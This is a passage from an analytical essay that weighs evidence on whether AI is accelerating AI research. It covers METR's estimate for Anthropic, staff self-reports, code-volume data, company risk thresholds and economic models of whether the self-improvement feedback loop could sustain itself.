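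Suppose one agent makes one unit of progress a day, and each doubling of the number of agents adds one more unit. A thousand agents would make about 11 units a day, and doubling their number would raise that by 9%. With the β of 0.25 used earlier, each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one about 19% harder to achieve. That is more than the 9% gain, so the loop would slow down. With Ord's estimate, doubling the number of agents raises research speed by 41–62%, so the loop would accelerate if experiment compute weren't the limit.

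According to Naam, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Neither Ord's estimate nor Anthropic's tests support such a large effect from extra copies of the same model.

Some evidence suggests that adding agents can help. Understanding AI describes a September study by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams of agents beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team succeeded. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. Much of AI research involves such tasks, but the study covered only a few examples.

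OpenAI also learned only recently how to train agents to work together. Brown says that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Adding more agents may help more as this training improves.

Faster work can still lead to more capable AI, because a swarm of agents that finishes its AI research experiments sooner brings forward the next, more capable model. Brown doesn't expect swarms to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he didn't rule out a threefold speedup.

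### Why is it hard to train on long tasks?

Instead of adding agents, a company could train its existing ones to make better decisions. But reinforcement learning requires some attempts to score higher than others, so a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each task, and each attempt either passes or fails. If each attempt has a 2% chance of passing, about 28% of tasks produce at least one success, but if the chance is 0.1%, fewer than 2% of tasks do.

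Patel, in *Questions about the Future of AI*, notes that developers can avoid this by rewarding partial progress. He adds that more capable models make more sensible guesses when stuck, so they can learn from tasks that rarely give a reward. Once a model succeeds occasionally, training can reinforce those successes, which may be one reason an ability can improve quickly after a long period of failure.

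Long tasks also provide fewer scores in the same amount of time. An agent can attempt a ten-minute task about 1,000 times in a week, but it can finish only one six-day project of the kind that Kirgis and colleagues set. Running 1,000 such projects in parallel would avoid the delay, but it could cost $3 million at the study's limit of $3,000 in API credit per project.

When a long task is scored only at the end, it is hard to tell which steps earned the score. Suppose an agent drops a promising method in hour five and submits a weak paper on day six, which is rejected. Training on that result may discourage the good engineering along with the bad decision, because the rejection doesn't show which step was the problem. Developers could score decisions along the way, but then someone has to know which decisions were good, and dropping a method after five hours is sometimes right.

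Developers hope that judgement learned on short, checkable tasks will carry over to long ones. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reports that companies have put great effort into this, apparently without large gains so far. Models can solve open problems but still have worse judgement than an intern in many areas, even within software engineering.

### Is there enough data on how to do research?

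Even if models had a better way to learn from long tasks, developers would need enough tasks to train them on. In July 2026, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presented the argument that developers lack data on research skill. In it, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, says that AI research combines many skills people learn through experience, including research taste and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done yet.

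Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most training text describes work without recording how people did it. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code is itself the work. For most other tasks he thinks the relevant data don't exist, so a model that learned far more from each example would still have nothing to learn from.

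Companies try to fill such gaps with training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds them, which describes one engineer spending about a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure. At that rate, fixing 1,000 failures would take about 20 engineer-years, which companies that spend billions of dollars a year on data can afford. Expertise is harder to buy. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that there are only so many top specialists to hire and that going too fast just produces "slop".

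Synthetic tasks could reduce the need for specialists. A model can write mathematics problems and keep those with verified answers as training data for the next model. Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, predicts that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist today. But each environment needs a reliable way to score the work. If AI can't yet tell a good research decision from a bad one, it may build thousands of environments that reward bad decisions.

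The AI companies' own work is a more promising source. Their researchers are available to answer questions, and every experiment can leave a record of the code, the settings and the result. OpenAI already uses such records in its Internal Research Debugging test. An agent could also predict the result of each experiment beforehand and receive a score when the experiment finishes. A company that ran 1,000 small experiments a week would collect about 50,000 scored predictions a year without needing experts to grade them.

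This weakens Reed's argument as it applies to AI research, because the work itself produces some of the data he thinks are missing. These data help much less with the largest decisions. If a full-scale training run takes three months, a company that does one at a time learns the results of four such decisions a year. The records also cover only experiments that people chose to run, so an agent wouldn't learn from them whether a rejected idea would have worked.

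Patel and Reed agree that better data have contributed more to AI progress than better algorithms, but they draw opposite conclusions. Patel paid for a study that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that data explained more of the progress in pre-training and had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. AI researchers can do this work without being experts in any other field, so Patel expects automated researchers to do it too. Reed concludes that better algorithms are no substitute for practice on real tasks. Patel's study is convincing about pre-training, where the internet supplies the raw material, but it is weaker evidence about skills that people have never written down.

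Tom Davidson expects better learning methods to reduce the need for data. He told Transformer that such methods must be possible, since people learn from a tiny fraction of the data AI needs. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. With a method that efficient, even a few large training runs might teach a model something about research judgement. Reed replies that an automated researcher would probably be worst at inventing a new way of learning. In that case, companies would need research taste to find the method meant to provide it.

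Reed expects these problems to delay an intelligence explosion by several years rather than prevent one. Much of his essay is about whether automated AI research would quickly produce systems that can cure diseases or run large companies. That is a different question, because AI could get faster and faster at improving AI software without quickly producing such systems.

### Limits that did not last

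People who predict that AI will stay bad at something have a poor record. Three years after LeCun called language models "doomed", the best of them had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Specialists on this question have made the same mistake. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated a factor of about two for Anthropic.

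Patel (2025), then a doubter, wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that training on checkable outcomes was "doomed" if AI was close to learning as people do. Early in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, largely because of developments in mathematics. Naam remains a sceptic but admits in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

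This record is a good reason to doubt the premise that the current weaknesses will persist for some time. But most of the limits AI has passed were on tasks with a clear score, where developers could train on thousands of attempts. Optimists have been wrong too, starting with I. J. Good. The record supports a forecast that AI will soon do most research tasks that a computer can mark, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will choose well between experiments that take three months to judge.

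## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly because AI helps with the research. This is the most direct evidence on whether AI's weaknesses are holding research back badly. If they were, companies would be improving their models no faster than they did before they had capable agents. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence for it.

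### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys and how much code teams produced. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it relied on Anthropic's records and staff.

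Three of those unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, are especially important. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). One date METR used was the day a model became available to most employees. This date puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline and is also when a model can start helping with research.

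METR then found that the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and what to assume about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had hardly accelerated, but according to Rodriguez, almost every version came out near two.

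Most of the people who worked on METR's study concluded, from the index and other evidence, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They had reasons to expect a smaller speedup, which METR gives in a summary that appears in German on uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Progress depends heavily on growing compute, and research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so a marked acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

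### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more computing power every year before October 2025, so compute could explain the acceleration only if that growth had sped up.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. If it has risen to only 1.3 times the old pace, AI adds about a quarter of the old pace, which would be useful but not dramatic.

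The timing is one reason to think AI caused the acceleration. The index began to climb faster around October 2025, when, as Rodriguez notes, Claude had just become good enough to write code by itself for hours. More staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubted that they could explain why it has lasted. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, which weakens the argument from timing. If METR is right, AI's contribution must have grown mainly since then, and little of the evidence for that is public.

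In the interviews Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher said the team had skipped some experiments when coding a single idea could take up to two days, but now tests many more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

AI speeds up research at Anthropic mostly by assisting people. METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, writes that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this may change soon. If METR is right, Anthropic doubled its pace while people still made the most important research decisions, so AI's poor research taste has not stopped it from speeding up the work around those decisions.

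METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against Lambert's view that computing power sets the speed of research, at least in the short term. But METR revised its understanding of the bottlenecks several times as it received more details, and is not confident in its conclusion. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding also does not rule out a bottleneck that slows progress without preventing it, the kind the CES formula describes when ρ is slightly below zero.

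### Conclusions without the evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic was allowed to remove anything non-public, and METR was allowed to disclose that material had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

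Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, but he agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

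Even full publication might not have settled the question. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. But outsiders might have weighed it differently, and they would have learned which parts of the research had accelerated. That matters for the stall argument because running experiments faster and choosing better experiments have different implications for whether progress would stall.

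### One large jump or a steeper trend?

Toby Ord reads the index differently, according to Rodriguez. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* made a similar point before METR's study. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. If Anthropic increased training compute unusually sharply for that one model, it brought forward progress that would otherwise have come later, and it can't repeat the increase with every model.

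Suppose the index rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 29 points in the year after, about 1.9 times the old rate. If 8 of those 29 points came from a single jump, the other 21 would be only 1.4 times the old rate. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above the line through the company's earlier models, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.7, released later, at only about one point above it. If the jump was 5.8 points, the remaining 23 or so would be about 1.5 times the old rate.

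The forum user dprkay fitted a model with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards. It matched the data quite well, with the later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had also considered a jump, and thought the newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible. If Mythos had brought only a jump, later models should have improved from the new level at the old rate.

Zvi concedes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that nothing changed apart from the jump. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5, while METR estimated 1.9, partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The public evidence for a steeper trend therefore depends on a few data points that outsiders can't test.

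The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the index was just the part of METR's reasoning that was not redacted, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a reason to give its judgement some weight, but nobody outside the two organisations can tell how much. On the public evidence alone, an acceleration of about 1.4 to 1.6 is at least as defensible as one of 1.9.

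### Did Anthropic only catch up with its rivals?

METR also got 1.4 in a separate calculation that included models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Another is that Anthropic had tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals had, so the index understated how good Anthropic's models were.

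The choice of baseline matters because a company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting what others already know. Suppose a company's index rises by 10 points a year while its rivals' indexes rise by 15, and it then gains 20 points in a year. Its pace has doubled, but it is only a third faster than its rivals' earlier pace. If AI research were accelerating for everyone, the best score from any company should eventually rise faster too.

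The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked this objection against public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced of it, according to Rodriguez. His change of mind gives the result some support because he was looking for a flaw. But he couldn't tell from public data how good each company's unreleased models were, and METR's case relies partly on those models.

The comparison with rivals is also weak evidence about the cause. If a company catches up by using AI to implement its rivals' known methods, AI has still helped it, though its progress may slow once it has caught up.

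### Progress on tasks with clear answers

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can score. Agents have improved fastest on such tasks, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested still chose poor experiments. A doubling of the AECI's growth may therefore overstate how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at research judgement.

The index can also understate progress. METR points out that scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems. A test whose hardest question is at the level of a student competition can't distinguish a model that wins the competition from one that solves a problem mathematicians have worked on for decades.

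METR's summary adds that the estimate may be too low because some growth rates have recently risen again and because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. It may be too high because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, or because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI.

### Why are self-reports weak evidence?

Anthropic's staff describe a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls in October, those who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that.

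The staff voted by adding emoji to a message, without much thought, and METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. Even accurate answers would describe uplift rather than acceleration, because a researcher who can set up an experiment 12 times as fast still has to wait for it to run.

A 2025 randomised trial by METR showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

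The trial is poor evidence about AI's effect today, because it tested early-2025 tools on code the developers already knew well, where an assistant can help least. But it does show how large the error in self-reports was. The developers thought their tasks had taken 0.8 times as long with AI as without it, when they had actually taken 1.19 times as long, so they overrated AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overrated it by the same factor, their true uplift would be 8 instead of 12. But nobody knows whether the error stays that small when people try to imagine working without a tool they use all day.

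METR tried to repeat the trial on a larger scale. When it published its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), around 40 developers had completed about 300 tasks. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that the trial then broke down because developers had become so used to AI that they would not work without it. Some commentators reported the results as an 18% productivity boost, but METR considered the data too compromised for a reliable estimate.

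A trial that leaves out developers who refuse to work without AI probably underestimates the average speedup, since those developers are likely to be the ones who think AI helps them most. Their refusal doesn't prove that AI makes them faster, though, because the developers in the first trial also thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

Careful surveys have some of the same problems as emoji votes. In the spring, METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about their use of AI and asked separately about their speed and the value of what they produced, which can differ a lot. If a researcher makes ten charts in the time that one used to take, and only two are worth having, speed has risen tenfold but value has only doubled. METR warned that people find it hard to answer such complex quantitative questions accurately.

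METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and concluded that the answers provided little information about the overall risk. The October polls were even more informal. They are most useful as a rough comparison over time, because similar staff gave an answer twice as high for a newer model.

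### From eight times the code to faster progress

Records of code don't depend on memory, but they have other problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer merged (added to the shared program after approval) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

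In July, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the research uplift from an eightfold increase in code. He assumed that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, and applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. In every model, coding agents alone gave researchers at Anthropic an uplift of more than 2x. Kwa presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. He noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

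In a simple model where code has a weight of one third in research output, eight times as much code doubles output if everything else stays the same, because 8^(1/3) = 2. With a weight of one half, output rises by a factor of 2.8.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about quality. Agents often write longer code than people do, and they make it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before. If finished work at Anthropic grew as slowly relative to code as releases did in the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, eight times as much code would mean about 1.7 times as much finished work. Kwa's result is therefore a less firm lower limit than it appears, though Anthropic's researchers also benefit from AI in ways that the amount of code doesn't measure.

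An uplift of two would not double the pace of AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out how large the uplift must be if METR is right. She works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps.

1. **From capabilities to software.** Models improve through larger training runs and through better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four while training compute grows no faster than before, software has to contribute three. If software had contributed two-thirds of the total instead of half, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times, because the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
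2. **From software to labour.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and ρ is 0, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast then takes an uplift of four to nine.
3. **From the start to today.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the same pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, it may need to be about ten.

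We can run the first two steps in the other direction, with software and training compute contributing equally at the start:

| Uplift for researchers | Pace of software progress | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, the smallest uplift that Kwa's models allow, the overall pace rises by a factor of only 1.2. To double the pace, AI has to make researchers about nine times as productive, or more once improvements have become harder to find. That is a larger gain than each researcher would get from nine assistants, because a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person. Cotra compares it to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else.

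Cotra finds that her figure fits the staff's claimed uplift of 12 surprisingly well. The agreement is only weak support, since the staff's number comes from emoji votes and hers from an assumed formula. If experiment compute is harder to replace, with ρ at −0.4 (the value Epoch AI took from manufacturing), tripling the pace of software progress would take an uplift of about 22. If the true uplift at Anthropic is closer to three or four, then either software responds to labour more strongly than in the formula, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Ord's lower estimate of the acceleration would require an uplift of only about three.

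### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic also tracks the share of its research that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work largely from beginning to end under human supervision. That share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% by August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so Claude's mistakes in judging research could affect both the research and the measure.

The share of work that AI leads doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work it leads and people did the rest as before, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The total effect could be larger because Claude also helps with the other 74%. It could be smaller if the tasks Claude leads are mostly ones the company could have done without, or if people spend a lot of time checking the results.

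The index is more informative about direction. It rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which fits METR's view that AI's contribution grew after the acceleration began. It also fits the staff's account that people are still in charge of most of the research, including the most important parts of training.

### Has progress passed Anthropic's own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards, defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic plans to protect its models better against theft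 and monitor its own AI development more closely by the time it reaches the threshold.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used one of the leading indicators in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97.

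The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The public version showed which side of the threshold the company's best guess was on, but not how close it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

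In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more.

By November, Anthropic had changed its position in the filing for its planned initial public offering. Cotra wrote on 6 November that Anthropic had said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in the latest filing Anthropic says it has now crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Companies amend such filings before a sale, so the two accounts probably describe different versions. Anthropic has said it is evaluating the implications, and McCandlish promised a separate report with the company's analysis.

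Anthropic's statement doesn't independently confirm METR's figure of two, since both draw on the same internal data. Under the definition, the company can also count progress that it expects but has not yet made. METR also used a different baseline from the policy's. It compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic grew faster in an earlier period, a pace of 1.9 times METR's baseline could still be well below the threshold.

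### What OpenAI's "High" rating means

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, which is a lower bar. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches that level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have helped in 2024.

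This definition is about uplift, so OpenAI could meet it without any acceleration. An extra engineer for each researcher might also add much less than the ninefold uplift that doubling the overall pace seems to require.

The framework's next level, "Critical", does refer to acceleration. It covers fully automated AI research, and one sign of it is achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Even METR's upper figure for Anthropic, three times the historical rate, is below that fivefold pace. On OpenAI's own researchers' tasks, agents finish about a third of four-to-eight-hour jobs unaided, which also suggests that they still need a good deal of direction.

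## Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A company can double the pace of its research with AI and still be far from an intelligence explosion. A tool that makes every researcher faster raises the pace once. The pace keeps rising by itself only if the faster research produces a better AI that raises the pace again, by at least as much as before.

Suppose a company does 100 units of research a month, and a new model raises this by 50. The extra research leads to a better model, which raises the pace again. The feedback factor is each gain divided by the one before. Assume the company also keeps adding staff and chips at its usual rate, which is just enough to make up for improvements getting harder to find.

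| | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.8 | Factor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Round 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Round 2 | 175 | 190 | 210 |
| Round 3 | 188 | 222 | 282 |
| Round 4 | 194 | 248 | 368 |
| Round 5 | 197 | 268 | 472 |
| Eventually | 200 | 350 | No limit |

With a factor of 0.5, research levels off at twice its starting speed, and with 0.8, at three and a half times. Everyone at the company would notice either speedup, but neither loop sustains itself. After two rounds, research with a factor of 1.2 is only 20% faster than with 0.5, so METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is compatible with all three factors.

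The length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, also matters. With a factor of 1.2, five rounds take two and a half years if each lasts six months, but only five months if each lasts one month. The factor may also rise as AI learns to do more of the research, or fall as the easiest improvements run out.

### Three links in the loop

Cunningham and colleagues used public data to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for AI progress to keep speeding up if the supply of human researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model, the answer depends on the product of three numbers.

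| Link | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better software makes models more capable | Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI | Past gains from more training compute, assuming that better software has the same effect |
| More capable models add to research effort | Each point adds about 9% | A fourfold uplift reported by Anthropic's staff, spread over 16 points |
| More research improves the software | Doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency (*r* = 1) | Software efficiency, staff and chips each grew about threefold a year |

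If software efficiency doubles, the index rises by 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this test, Anthropic would have a self-sustaining loop if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research roughly 15% more productive.

The 9% comes from a rough comparison. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear uplift from AI. By April 2026 the company's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by just under half. The feedback factor is then about 0.56, and the loop would have to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

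Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's own productivity, and a fourfold uplift in that only doubles research on Cotra's assumptions about compute. That doubling works out to 4% per point and a feedback factor of 0.28.

But an average since February 2025 can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points took the uplift from none to 1.4 times, and the last 8 took it from 1.4 to 4 times. Each early point would then have added 4%, and each later point 14%, which is almost enough to sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

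The estimate for the last link could change the conclusion by itself. The figure of threefold yearly growth in software efficiency is a 2024 estimate for pre-training. A 2026 estimate for the whole process of building a model is tenfold. At that rate, if research inputs still grew threefold, *r* would be about 2 and the threshold would drop to 7% per point, below the 9%.

Research inputs may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If running agents made up 5% of research spending and grew at that pace, total research effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year. If software efficiency still grew threefold a year, *r* would be about 0.7 and the threshold would rise to 21%.

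Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists who wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. A feedback factor below 1 is therefore a reasonable best guess, but plausible changes to the inputs could raise it above 1.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

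Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion in September. He calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times as strong to sustain itself, which means its current feedback factor is 0.1–0.2.

Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues give the same range if AI labour makes up a tenth of research spending. This is a reconstruction, and Naam may have combined his inputs differently.

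1. **Compare a better model with more copies.** A model that scores one point higher is worth about as much as 15–30% more copies of the old one.
2. **Allow for AI's part in research.** If a company spends its budget efficiently, the share that goes on running AI researchers shows how much research responds to having more of them. With a share of 10%, one extra point adds 1.5–3% to research effort.
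3. **Compare the result with the threshold.** The loop needs about 15% per point, which is 5–10 times as much.

All these inputs predate METR's November study, and two are especially weak. The estimate of a better model's value comes from research published in 2023 and combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. The 10% share is an assumption, because Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what AI companies spend on running AI researchers. The threshold is also uncertain, for the reasons already given.

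AI labour's share of research spending is probably also changing fastest. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to around $150 in June and $600 by late August. If the share rose from 10% to 30%, the feedback factor would triple to 0.3–0.6. At the higher value for a better model, the loop would sustain itself once the share reached just over half. At the lower value, the loop would not quite sustain itself even if AI labour made up all research spending.

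A better model may be worth more than 15–30% extra copies. Naam himself argues that extra agents add very little on the hardest problems. If so, matching a better model on those problems would take a great many copies of the old one, and each gain in capability would strengthen the loop more than this calculation implies.

As a rough check, technical workers told METR in a spring survey that AI had raised their productivity by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2–4% per point, which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak to sustain itself. But most technical workers don't have the models or computing power that researchers at Anthropic have.

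Naam also pointed to how little AI does alone, citing OpenAI's figures on unaided success and a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously. This is good evidence that people are still needed, but it doesn't measure how strong the feedback is, because AI can speed up research a great deal while people stay in charge.

His main argument doesn't depend on this evidence. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but thinks diminishing returns would prevent runaway improvement unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

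### The rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude from their own model of self-improving AI that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would fit the pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

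Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much each advance adds to research, as well as on the resources it takes. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, each further point on the ECI takes about a sixth more training compute than the one before, unless the software improves. The compute needed per point would therefore have risen throughout the years of rapid progress. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must make research more productive by about the same proportion, hence the 15% threshold. Garicano and Imas have good evidence about the resources that progress takes, but how much each advance adds to research is much harder to measure.

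METR's study drew sceptical responses, including from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who were speaking for themselves. Some critics complained of a lack of rigour, and others raised a related objection, that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

Comparing the growth rates of spending and the index is difficult, because ten times as much training compute adds only about 15 points to the index. Spending will therefore nearly always seem to grow faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic also needs chips to run its agents and experiments, so a stronger version of the objection remains. If AI helps more now partly because the company runs more agents on more chips, some of that help would stop growing once the number of chips was fixed.

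Better software may also need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new methods improve a model only up to a limit set by its training compute. Suppose a company has enough compute to benefit from software up to a level of 100. Raising the software from 50 to 100 doubles the model's capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing until the company buys more chips.

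Past progress looks somewhat like this, since many of the largest efficiency gains appeared only at large scale. But researchers may have developed such methods because they expected compute to keep growing. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for other methods.

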